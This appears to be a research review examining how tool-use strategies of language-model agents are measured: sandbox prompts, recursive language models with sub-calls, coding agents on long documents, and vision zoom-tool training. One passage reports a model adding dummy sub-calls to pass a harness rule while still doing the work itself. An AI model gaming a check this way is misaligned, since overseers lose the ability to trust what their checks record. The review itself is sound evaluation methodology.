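The paper prints its full system prompt, which describes the tools and also includes instructions on how to work. One step in its numbered workflow is that the model "MUST write code to a file and execute it". The prompt also encourages the model to install packages and to use outside data, computation and simulation, and it includes the sentence "The more comprehensive and computational your approach, the better". It forbids the model to write an answer into its code without deriving it by computation.

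Under the definition used here, computing was not an uninstructed strategy in this study, because the prompt required it. Fetching outside resources wasn't one either, since the prompt suggested it. File management is a mixed case. The prompt told the model to save its code and answer in files, and when the documents existed only as files, the model had to open them somehow.

The published prompt didn't tell the model to replace RDKit with OPSIN, to search a report for a word before reading it, or to generate sentences by trying combinations. Cheng, Huang and colleagues contrast the models' behaviour with "pre-defined workflows", which is accurate for these specific steps. But the rules count any package installation, any file command and any long loop, which are the kinds of action that the prompt encouraged. A detector for an uninstructed strategy would have to be narrower. For example,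 it could look for a search of a document before the first attempt to read it.

To measure how much the prompt contributed, a tester could keep the description of the folders and tools, remove the workflow and the encouragement, and rerun the tasks. The paper doesn't report such an ablation, but it would be easy to set up. The researchers' software package, LLM-in-Sandbox, reads its prompt from a replaceable file and saves the trajectory of every run.

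Even wording that doesn't mention tools can change how often a model calls one. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave six open models the same questions in five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. On questions about networks of connected points, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in nearly every run under one wording and in fewer than a third under another. The difference came mainly from a clause about the format of the answer. Removing it reduced the gap between the highest and lowest call rates from 69 percentage points to 9.

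Qwen3 models with 14 billion or more parameters called the tools under almost every wording, while the older Qwen2.5-72B varied more with the wording than any other model tested. The large models in the sandbox study might also have used the computer heavily under a neutral prompt, but the published results can't show whether they would have. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recommend reporting call frequency under several wordings. The five instructions that Sun and colleagues used, which range from requiring tool use to banning it, would also work here. The sandbox prompt is close to requiring it.

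### Gains and losses

The table gives each model's score in the sandbox minus its tool-free score, in percentage points. The last column is the unweighted average of the six differences.

| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 | +2.7 |
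| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 | +6.1 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 | +3.6 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 | −3.6 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons. The largest gain was Qwen3-Coder's 15.5 points in mathematics, and the largest loss was Qwen3-4B's 13.5 points in the same domain. Biomedicine was the only domain where three models' scores fell.

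Some of these changes could be due to chance. In biomedicine, GPT-5 answered 279 of the 500 questions correctly without the sandbox and 245 with it. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives p = 0.04, but with 42 comparisons, about two would fall below 0.05 even if the sandbox had no effect. MiniMax's drop on instructions, from 219 of 300 to 184, is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.003). Because both conditions use the same questions, a better test would count the answers gained and lost separately, as a later study of image tools does.

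The score changes also differed between versions of the paper. In the first version, *LLM-in-Sandbox Elicits General Agentic Intelligence*, Qwen3-Coder gained 24.2 points in mathematics and Qwen3-4B lost only 5.9. On long documents, Qwen3-4B lost 25.0 points in the first version and gained 1.9 in the later one, mostly because its tool-free score dropped from 30.8% to 8.6%. The later version doesn't explain this drop. In physics, the researchers switched to a larger judging model, and the five large models' scores fell by 10 to 21 points. The switch also turned Kimi's loss of 1.4 points into a gain of 1.7, so the direction of that change is weak evidence about the model.

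The prompt is one of several possible explanations for the losses that are real. It bans unexplained answers and gives `answer = "A"` as an example of what not to write, but a multiple-choice medical question calls for a single letter, which the model often has to find from knowledge because there is nothing to compute. The researchers made small adjustments to the prompt for each domain, so they may have relaxed this rule for medicine. Models also took the fewest turns on medical questions, 6.5 on average.

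A tool can also lower a model's accuracy just by being available. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions with and without a related tool that couldn't help, such as a weather lookup for a question about the atmosphere. With the tool available, the share answered correctly fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. In one failure it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast's accuracy didn't fall. A general-purpose computer is less likely to make a model treat a question as out of bounds, so this mechanism may not explain GPT-5's loss. But without a tool-free baseline, Paturi and colleagues couldn't have told that the models knew the answers.

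Following the tool-calling procedure may have hurt Qwen3-4B's performance more than running the tools helped it. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) separates these two effects when comparing tool use with plain step-by-step reasoning. For a Qwen3-4B model, the penalty from following the procedure was more than twice the gain from running the tools. The problem was worst in tasks with a chain of calculations, where an early error carries through to the end. These results would be consistent with Qwen3-4B's large loss in mathematics, though the paper used a different harness and different problems.

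### How the paper defines a strong model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit from the computer and weak ones struggle. But their case studies define strong models as those that score higher with the computer than without it, so the conclusion is partly circular. When they report usage rates, they count every model except Qwen3-4B as strong.

Ranking the models by their tool-free scores avoids the circularity, and it puts the "strong" Qwen3-Coder slightly below Qwen3-4B. Averaged over the six domains, Qwen3-Coder scored 28.7% without the computer and Qwen3-4B scored 29.6%. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored higher without a computer (46.0%) than Qwen3-Coder did with one (41.5%). GPT-5 had the highest tool-free average, at 67.2%, but its average gain from the computer was less than half of Qwen3-Coder's.

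General ability therefore doesn't predict the gain very well in this sample. Qwen3-Coder's training on code is a more plausible reason for its success, but the model is also larger than Qwen3-4B, and comparing two models can't separate the effect of training from that of size. A future study could test the training explanation by sorting models in advance, for instance by coding benchmark score, and then comparing their gains.

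The paper also proposes the gain as a measure of how well a model can use a computer. This would be misleading across versions, because the possible gain shrinks as the tool-free score rises. GPT-5 scored 87.8% in mathematics without the computer, so it could gain at most 12.2 points, and it gained 10.1. A successor that scored 98% without the computer could gain at most 2 points, even if it used the computer better.

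The differences in usage are a separate finding, and they don't depend on the circular definition in the same way.

| | Outside resources | File management | Computation | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six "strong" models | 6.2% | 21.1% | 12.5% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 23.7 |

Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many turns as the six other models did on average, and it used each strategy in a much smaller share of its turns. The researchers describe it as wandering in the sandbox. Comparing one small model with that average can't show that the strategies caused the gains. Across domains, more use doesn't reliably go with more benefit. The six models computed in only 5.4% of their physics turns and gained 5.1 points on average, while in biomedicine they computed in 12.7% of turns and lost 0.4 points. To test for a causal effect, a researcher would have to block one strategy,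 for example by cutting off the internet, and see how far the scores fell.

### Counting per turn or per task

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B in the sandbox by reinforcement learning. The model practised on general reading tasks with the source texts stored as files, and the reward depended on its final answer. It improved in all six domains, and its mathematics score in the sandbox rose from 32.5% to 53.3%. Its usage rates also rose, which the paper presents as increased use of the computer's capabilities. But the average number of turns fell from 23.7 to 7.0, so the same data can also be read as a decline in use.

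Multiplying the rate per turn by the average number of turns gives the approximate number of turns per task in which the strategy appeared.

| Strategy | Per turn, before | Per turn, after | Per task, before | Per task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside resources | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| File management | 2.9% | 7.3% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Computation | 2.9% | 7.2% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

File management became two and a half times as common per turn, even though it fell by about a quarter per task, because turns without any file operation fell much more steeply, from about 23.0 per task to 6.5. The trained model had mostly stopped wasting turns, possibly in part because a training rule gave no reward to runs that reached the turn or length limit without submitting an answer.

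These products are approximate, because an average rate times an average length need not equal the average count, but they are probably close. For the other six models, weighting each domain's rate by its average number of turns reproduces the paper's overall rates to the first decimal place. The researchers therefore seem to have pooled turns across domains, which would make the multiplication valid. A greater worry is that the usage rates are identical in both versions of the paper, although Qwen3-4B's scores changed. The rates may come from earlier runs than the current scores do.

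Neither way of counting gives the adoption rate. An average of 0.51 matching turns per task means that at most 51% of tasks contained a matching turn, and before training the maximum was 69%. Adoption could still have risen, and checking whether it did requires the trajectories. For example, if a tenth of the old runs had seven file operations each and half of the new runs had one each, the average would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.5 while adoption rose from 10% to 50%.

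The detector's rules must have missed many of the ways the model wrote its answers. Every finished task required an answer in a file, but the rules found file management in only about half a turn per task.

The choice of denominator also changes comparisons between domains. Among the other six models, file management was most frequent per turn in the instruction tasks, at 29.9% of turns, compared with 26.2% in the long-document tasks. But the long-document tasks averaged 27.2 turns and the instruction tasks 10.2, so the long-document tasks had more turns with file operations per task, about 7.1 compared with 3.1.

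The same problem can arise between model releases. If a newer version finishes tasks in half as many turns but runs the same number of file searches per task, its search rate per turn doubles. Reporting the number of turns next to the rate would let readers correct for this.

### Two baselines for the same files

The long-document tasks seem to show a large benefit from storing documents as files. To test this, the researchers also ran the models in the sandbox with the documents in the prompt. The result with files can therefore be compared with two baselines, this condition and the tool-free one.

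| Model | Files in sandbox | Prompt in sandbox | Tool-free | Gain over prompt in sandbox | Gain over tool-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | 11.9% | 60.5% | +49.9 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 66.3% | 66.3% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 16.8% | 60.8% | +47.0 | +3.0 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 58.5% | 61.0% | 52.3% | −2.5 | +6.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 61.8% | 51.0% | 60.3% | +10.8 | +1.5 |
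| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 30.5% | 24.6% | −6.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 11.8% | 8.6% | −1.3 | +1.9 |
| Average | 49.6% | 35.6% | 47.6% | +14.0 | +2.0 |

Claude scored 49.9 points higher with files than with the prompt in the sandbox, but only 1.3 points higher than with ordinary text generation. The 1.3-point difference is 247 correct answers out of 400 instead of 242, which could easily be chance. MiniMax's score with files was higher than one of these baselines and lower than the other.

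The paper emphasises that models scored an average of 14 points higher with the documents in the sandbox than with them in the prompt. Nearly all of that gain comes from Claude and DeepSeek, and the other five models gained an average of 0.2 points. With the documents in the prompt, Claude and DeepSeek each answered about 60% of the questions without the sandbox but only 11.9% and 16.8% with it. Something therefore went wrong when they had the sandbox and the long prompt together.

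The paper doesn't explain these low scores. One possible cause is the trajectory limit, which was 131,072 tokens for long-document tasks, including the prompt. If the same limit applied here, documents of 100,000 tokens would have left only about 31,000 for the model's reasoning, tool calls and their results. Without tools, Claude could write up to 64,000 tokens. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the documents in the prompt, though it may have needed less room. Counting the runs that ended at the limit without an answer would test this explanation.

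The first gain matters to someone who already runs a model in this sandbox and is choosing where to put the documents, and the second to someone deciding whether to replace an ordinary long prompt with a sandbox. For the second person, the main benefit is probably lower token use. On the long-document tasks, Kimi used 21,700 tokens per question with files and 91,800 without the sandbox, at about the same accuracy. In chemistry, however, DeepSeek used 22,000 tokens in the sandbox instead of 3,600, for a gain of 1.1 points.

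Neither baseline isolates the effect of searching a document before reading it, because both comparisons also change where the text is stored, and the second changes the prompt and the harness too. An ablation could store the documents as files in both conditions but restrict the model in one condition to reading each file from start to finish. Experiments in which models use code to split long texts and pass the pieces to further model calls come closer to such a test.

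## Long texts handled through a Python session

In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the harness stores a long text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's prompt, much as the sandbox in the previous section stored documents as files. The prompt contains the question and the length of the text. To see any of the text, the model has to write code that prints it. The harness runs the code, returns the output (cut short if it is long) and keeps all variables for the next turn.

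The code can also call a function, `llm_query`, which sends a passage and a question to another model and stores the reply in a variable. The name "recursive" refers to these sub-calls, although in the main experiments the second model only answers in text, without a session of its own. A run ends when the model writes its answer or names a variable that holds it. The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B and GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini answering GPT-5's sub-calls.

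In one trajectory, GPT-5 had 1,000 documents (8.3 million tokens) and had to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. It first searched for words from the question, such as "festival", and for its own guesses, such as the Philippine province La Union. One search found a promising article, which GPT-5 sent to a sub-call that returned a name. GPT-5 made two more sub-calls to check the name and then answered correctly, at a total cost of eight cents.

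### What the prompts asked for

Zhang and colleagues describe several such patterns as emergent, but they mostly give examples and don't report how often the patterns occurred. The study also used different prompts with and without sub-calls, and the two prompts encourage different strategies.

| Strategy | Evidence of frequency | Prompt with sub-calls | Prompt without sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|
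| Printing the start of the text | Common in "most trajectories", no count | Says to look at the text first | Gives code that prints the first 10,000 characters |
| Keyword search | "Frequently observed", no count | Not mentioned | Gives code for it |
| Splitting and delegating | Examples, plus average number of sub-calls | Gives four code examples | Recommends splitting only |
| Checking the answer | "Several instances" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

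The model was instructed to split the text and delegate the pieces, so this was not an uninstructed strategy. In the main prompt, the model is "strongly encouraged" to use sub-calls as much as possible. The prompt describes the whole procedure, which is to choose a way to split the text, ask the same question about each piece, save the replies and combine them with a final call. It also suggests a batch size of ten documents per call. Looking at the text first and keeping partial results in variables were also instructions.

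Keyword search was uninstructed when the model had sub-calls but instructed when it didn't, so a detector applied to both sets of trajectories would count uninstructed searches in one and instructed searches in the other. Checking the answer was uninstructed in both, but it didn't always help. In one run, Qwen3-Coder had the finished answer in a variable, rebuilt it five times with more sub-calls, then ignored the variable and wrote out a wrong answer.

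Qwen3-Coder's prompt also contained a warning against making too many sub-calls, which GPT-5's did not. Without it, the model tried to make a sub-call for everything, making thousands on basic tasks. The warning recommends about 200,000 characters per call, then confusingly gives the example of dividing 1,000 lines into groups of five. Even with the warning, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function in one run that made a separate call for every line. On one benchmark, it averaged about 500 sub-calls in its correct runs, far more than GPT-5. The prompt advised against tiny batches, so the model wasn't following instructions when it used them, but the difference in sub-calls between the two models was measured under different prompts.

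Training can turn an instructed strategy into an uninstructed one. Zhang and colleagues filtered Qwen3-Coder's trajectories down to 1,072 and trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on turns from them. They still included advice on splitting the text in the smaller model's prompt. If a developer trained a model this way and then removed the advice, any splitting the model still did would count as uninstructed.

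### Removing the sub-calls

To find out how much the sub-calls contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation in which the model kept the Python session but lost `llm_query`. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, a study from Apple, repeated the comparison with the same two models on three of the four tasks:

- CodeQA: 50 multiple-choice questions about code repositories
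- BrowseComp+: 150 questions, each with 1,000 documents
- OOLONG: 50 questions that require classifying nearly every line of a long list
- OOLONG-Pairs: 20 questions that ask for every pair of users meeting some condition (not repeated)

The scores below come from the original study. The last column gives the effect of sub-calls in the Apple study.

| Task | Model | Text in prompt | Session only | Session and sub-calls | Effect of sub-calls | Effect when repeated |
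|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| BrowseComp+ | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| BrowseComp+ | Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.5 | +20.5 | +2.5 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | +4.5 | +6.6 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 | +14.1 | – |
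| OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | +5.8 | – |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp+, all four effects changed sign. The largest, Qwen3-Coder's 10-point loss on CodeQA, is a difference of only five questions out of 50 (p is about 0.4). Neither study gives good reason to think sub-calls help or hurt on these tasks, or that their effect differs between the two models.

Sub-calls improved scores on OOLONG every time, which makes sense because the model has to decide, for example, whether a question asks for a place or a person, and simple code can only guess at this from keywords. But the size of the gain is very uncertain. For GPT-5 it fell from 20.5 points to 2.5, mainly because the model's score without sub-calls rose from 36.0% to 50.5%.

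The baseline score on BrowseComp+ is zero because the documents don't fit in either model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), which makes the effect of the session itself look enormous. Some CodeQA repositories don't fit either. These results are useful for showing that a model does better when it can access the text, but they provide little evidence about strategy. OOLONG does fit, and there the session alone lowered GPT-5's score by 8 points in the original study and raised it by 6.5 in the repetition.

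OOLONG-Pairs also fits in GPT-5's prompt, yet the model scored only 0.04% that way with no tools, probably partly because the answer is so long. In one trajectory the code found 131 matching users, which makes 8,515 pairs, and a short loop can list them all. Zhang and colleagues also tested CodeAct, a harness in which the model can run code but the text stays in the prompt. GPT-5 scored 24.7% with CodeAct, 43.9% with the text in a variable and 58.0% when it could also make sub-calls, so most of the gain on this task came without sub-calls.

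### What changed along with the sub-calls

The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, because the prompt changed too. The prompt without `llm_query` dropped four examples of splitting and delegating, and added examples of printing and keyword search. For GPT-5, the ablation also removed a second model. A cleaner test would give both conditions the same general advice and no worked examples, so the prompts would differ only in the description of the function.

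Advice about splitting a problem can have large effects on its own. In a separate experiment on long reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 hints on how to break problems into parts, with no Python session. Its overall score fell from 38.7% to 28.6%. Its logic score fell from 53.6% to 19.1%, while its mathematics score rose from 26.0% to 37.0%.

Extra computation could also explain some of the gains, but it doesn't seem to explain the one on OOLONG-Pairs. On BrowseComp+, GPT-5 cost an average of $0.99 per question with sub-calls and $0.44 without. On OOLONG-Pairs, it scored 14 points higher with sub-calls, even though the cost was $0.33, compared with $0.69 without them. Cost is an imperfect measure of computation here because GPT-5-mini is cheaper per token.

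Alizadeh and colleagues tested a method called SRLM, in which the model attempts each question eight times in separate sessions. SRLM keeps the attempts that gave the most common answer, then picks one using the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. With this method and no sub-calls, GPT-5 scored 74.1% on CodeQA, 94.6% on BrowseComp+ and 60.7% on OOLONG, compared with 59.5%, 86.0% and 53.0% for a single attempt with sub-calls.

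They conclude that recursion is not the main source of the gains. Their result shows that a model can do without it, but the comparison matches time rather than computation, and eight parallel attempts take about as long as one while using more computation. The conclusion also depends on the task. They point out that on CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder went from 20.0% to 53.8% with the session alone and only to 59.8% with sub-calls. On OOLONG, where the text fits in the prompt, their own figures are 36.0% without the session, 39.1% with the session alone and 45.7% with sub-calls, so the sub-calls account for 6.6 of the 9.7 points gained.

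### Deeper recursion

If a sub-call gets its own Python session, it can make further sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. At depth 1, sub-calls are ordinary model calls, while at depth 2 they can open their own sessions. One task was to find a number hidden in unrelated text and the other was OOLONG, with texts of up to about 65,000 tokens. Each score comes from one run of 20 questions.

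| Task | Model | Text in prompt | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden number | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Hidden number | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Accuracy fell from depth 1 to depth 2 in three of the four rows, but only by three questions or fewer. DeepSeek's drop from 85% to 70% is three questions (p = 0.45), and both OOLONG drops are less than two. The increase in time is much clearer. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find the hidden number with the text in its prompt, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

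Wang describes three types of failure. In the first, the model lost track of the text. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a passage, DeepSeek at depth 2 listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20 and so on). In the second, the model confused the session with its reply to the user, as when Kimi returned a Python `print` statement instead of an answer. In the third, the model did excessive checking and explaining. DeepSeek spent over 12 minutes on one OOLONG question and produced a long step-by-step essay instead of the short answer requested. Wang gives examples but doesn't count how often each type occurred.

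The most impressive gain in the table, DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG, is largely due to how the answers were scored. According to an appendix, the model had found the answers in the 0% run but wrote them as long explanations, which the scoring program rejected. Every Kimi run with a session also failed at first, until Wang repaired the part of the harness that reads the model's output, which couldn't handle the markers around Kimi's reasoning.

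Deeper recursion may suit some models and tasks better than others. In a revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues found that it helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs but mostly hurt Qwen3-Coder. Their prompt for greater depths also adds advice on when to open a nested session, so this comparison too changes both the guidance and the tool. Wang's texts were also fairly short. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 did slightly better without the session on short inputs, and Alizadeh and colleagues often saw the same below 131,000 tokens.

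### Ordinary coding agents

A coding agent that can search files and run scripts offers another way to test whether a model needs to be told to delegate. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, a question and the location of the text, with its default system prompt and no advice on strategy. They also ran the recursive harness on 200 sampled questions from each of four of their benchmarks.

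| Benchmark | GPT-5 without tools | Recursive harness | Codex | Cost, recursive | Cost, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oolong-Synthetic | 59.2 | 64.4 | 71.8 | $0.92 | $0.19 |
| Oolong-Real | 22.5 | 23.1 | 33.7 | $0.09 | $0.42 |
| LongBench-v2 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 61.5 | $0.36 | $0.13 |
| Natural Questions | 27.0 | 55.3 | 56.0 | $0.63 | $0.11 |

Codex scored higher on all four, although its lead on the last is negligible, and it cost less on three. These results are good evidence that a model can handle long texts well without a prompt that prescribes sub-calls. They don't show that code alone explains the scores, since Codex can also read passages directly and the two harnesses differ in tools and prompts. On LongBench-v2, Codex did no better than GPT-5 without tools.

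Cao and colleagues measured how much Codex searched, read and programmed on each benchmark, whereas Zhang and colleagues did not count strategies. Codex searched most on BrowseComp-Plus, wrote the most code on the Oolong tasks and wrote almost none on LongBench-v2. In one Oolong run, it had to find which user had the most contradictory sentence pairs among 1,772. It wrote a script that looked for words such as "no" and "never", inspected the results and then added more patterns. Cao and colleagues say these strategies arose without explicit instruction, which is true of their own prompts. But Codex's default prompt may recommend search commands, as the OpenHands prompt does.

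The counts also depended on how the researchers stored the text. With BrowseComp-Plus in one large file, Codex averaged 31.1 searches per question and 0.6 uses of `sed`, a command that can extract chosen lines. With each document in its own file, it averaged 18.5 searches and 4.5 uses of `sed`. The model and the questions were the same, so a change in file layout can distort a comparison between versions, just as a reworded tool description can.

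Other results favour delegation. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) built a system in which an agent writes a script that starts many other agents, each with its own files and tools. With GPT-5, it scored 81.4% on Oolong-Synthetic, against 71.8% for Codex. They attribute the gain to the harness, which is reasonable because both systems used the same model. However, the harness combines delegation with planning and other features. The Codex score also appears to be Cao and colleagues' published figure, not the result of a new run under matched conditions.

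*LCM* (2026) also reports that its system beat Anthropic's Claude Code on OOLONG, and uses this result to reject the claim that recursive context management is "just Claude Code". But the system's software manages the model's memory by fixed rules, so even if it works better, the result is not evidence about a strategy the model chose.

The recursive harness can also sharply lower scores on tasks that don't suit it. *DAR* (2026) tested a version of it on problems that require applying written rules to cases. GPT-5.1 scored 86.3% on the airline problems when prompted directly and 88.9% in an ordinary agent harness, but only 12.5% in the recursive one. On a task with a fixed set of possible answers, its score fell by less than 2 points. The recursive runs were limited to ten rounds and 50 sub-calls, and these limits may have caused some of the loss.

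### Sub-calls that delegate nothing

A model may do the work in code even when sub-calls are available. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tried to use the recursive harness as a baseline on reasoning problems, but the model often solved them in Python without delegating. The paper then made the harness reject any block of code that didn't contain a sub-call, but the model added dummy sub-calls and kept solving the problems itself. Finally, the paper restricted the code to simple operations, such as splitting and joining text, so that all the real work had to go through another model.

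Under the first rule, a detector that looked for `llm_query` would have recorded delegation in every accepted block of code. To count real delegation, it would have to check whether the model used the reply. One way is to replace the reply with an empty one, rerun the rest of the trajectory, and see whether the answer changes. This test would miss some genuine but redundant calls, such as a second check of a correct answer, so it should supplement a human reading of the trajectories.

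## Zooming into images: separating the tool's benefit from the model's own improvement

When a newer model scores higher with a tool than an older one did, it may use the tool better, or it may have become better at the task and would have improved without the tool too. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for telling these apart, called Measure-Explain-Diagnose, and applies it to models that answer questions about images and can call a tool to crop and enlarge part of an image. Zooming helps with small details, and Anthropic's guide to building such a tool demonstrates it on a crowded chart of six data series, with the answer printed in tiny type.

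### Splitting a change in score

Ma and colleagues saved copies of each model at regular points in training, called checkpoints, and gave every checkpoint the same questions twice. In the tool-free condition, the model saw only the image and the question. In the tool-available condition, the prompt also contained the tool's schema (the text that gives its name, purpose and arguments), and the model could call the tool or leave it alone. For the checkpoint at time t, the method uses three quantities:

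- Tool-free accuracy, A_free(t), is the share of questions the model answers correctly without the tool.
- Tool-available accuracy, A_tool(t), is the share it answers correctly with the tool on offer.
- The gap is G(t) = A_tool(t) − A_free(t).

The change in tool-available accuracy since the start of training then splits exactly into two parts:

A_tool(t) − A_tool(0) = [A_free(t) − A_free(0)] + [G(t) − G(0)]

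The first bracket is the tool-free change and the second is the tool-induced change. For example, if tool-free accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while tool-available accuracy rises from 52% to 65%, the total change of 13 points consists of 10 tool-free points and 3 tool-induced points.

To summarise a whole training run, Ma and colleagues plot both changes against time and measure the area between each curve and zero, counting area below zero as positive. The tool contribution ratio is the tool-induced area divided by the sum of the two areas. A ratio near 0 means the gap changed little compared with tool-free accuracy, and a ratio near 1 means the reverse.

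### Answers gained and answers lost

The gap is a net figure. A gap of +4 points could come from a tool that corrects 4 answers in every 100 and spoils none, or from one that corrects 24 and spoils 20. To see which, Ma and colleagues sort the questions by the tool-free result. Let F be the share that the model fails without the tool and S the share that it solves, so that S equals tool-free accuracy. Tool-available accuracy is then

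A_tool = F × P(right | F) + S × P(right | S)

Subtracting S gives the gap. Because P(right | S) − 1 equals −P(wrong | S), the result is

G = F × P(right | F) − S × P(wrong | S)

Each part divides again by whether the model called the tool, which makes four terms. Each is a product of three factors. Mass is the share of all questions that fall in the group (F or S). Policy is how often the model called the tool on that group, or how often it didn't, depending on the term. Quality is how often the stated outcome followed.

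Suppose a model attempts 100 questions and solves 60 without the tool. With the tool available, it makes a call on 20 of the 40 it had failed and gets 6 of them right. It also gets 2 of the other 20 right without a call. Of the 60 it had solved, it makes a call on 15 and gets 3 of them wrong. It also gets 1 of the other 45 wrong without a call. The factors for the last two terms in the table depend partly on the assumption that 15 of those 60 questions led to a call.

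| Term | Without the tool | With the tool on offer | Mass × policy × quality | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call gain | Wrong | Called, right | 40/100 × 20/40 × 6/20 | +6 |
| Schema gain | Wrong | Didn't call, right | 40/100 × 20/40 × 2/20 | +2 |
| Call harm | Right | Called, wrong | 60/100 × 15/60 × 3/15 | −3 |
| Schema harm | Right | Didn't call, wrong | 60/100 × 45/60 × 1/45 | −1 |
| Gap | | | | +4 |

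The factors help explain why a term changes. If the model improves until it fails only 20 questions, but still calls the tool on half of its failures and corrects 30% of those, its call gain falls from 6 points to 3. The gain falls because the model has fewer failures left to correct, while its tool use stays the same. If it instead called the tool less often, the policy factor would fall.

Counting gains and losses separately also allows a better significance test than comparing two percentages. If the tool made no difference, each of the 12 changed answers would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would then occur 39% of the time, so this example is weak evidence that the tool helps. With 80 gains and 40 losses in 1,000 questions, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be well below 0.1%.

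### What training changed

Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two of Alibaba's vision models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 14,700 questions. The models could use the tool and were rewarded only for a correct final answer. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with this tool. They tested both models at 21 checkpoints, including the starting point, on six benchmarks with questions about fine details in images. The table gives averages over the benchmarks, with gaps computed before rounding.

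| | Qwen2.5-VL, start | Qwen2.5-VL, end | Qwen3-VL, start | Qwen3-VL, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Tool-available accuracy | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| Gap, in points | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.2 | +4.9 |
| Failures corrected after a call | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Successes lost after a call | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

The contribution ratios were 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, and the paper concludes that tool-free improvement accounts for over 70% of what the models learned. However, the ratio doesn't distinguish tool-induced gains from losses. Qwen2.5-VL's tool-available score rose by 23.4 points, of which 15.0 were tool-free and 8.4 tool-induced. Qwen3-VL's rose by 13.0 points, with a tool-free gain of 16.3 and a tool-induced loss of 3.3, so its ratio of 0.22 doesn't mean that better tool use supplied 22%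 of its progress.

Noise also biases the ratio upwards. Random fluctuations in the gap add area whether they go up or down, so even a tool with no effect would have a ratio above zero. The start and end scores, split into their two parts, are easier to interpret than the ratio.

The last two rows of the table support the paper's main finding, that training mostly reduced the harm from tool calls. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on questions it could already solve without it, it got 40% of them wrong at the start of training and only 4% by the end. In both models, tool calls corrected failures at about the same rate at the start and end, and the confidence intervals overlap. Of Qwen2.5-VL's tool-induced gain of 8.4 points, the first 6.4 only brought the model back to its tool-free level.

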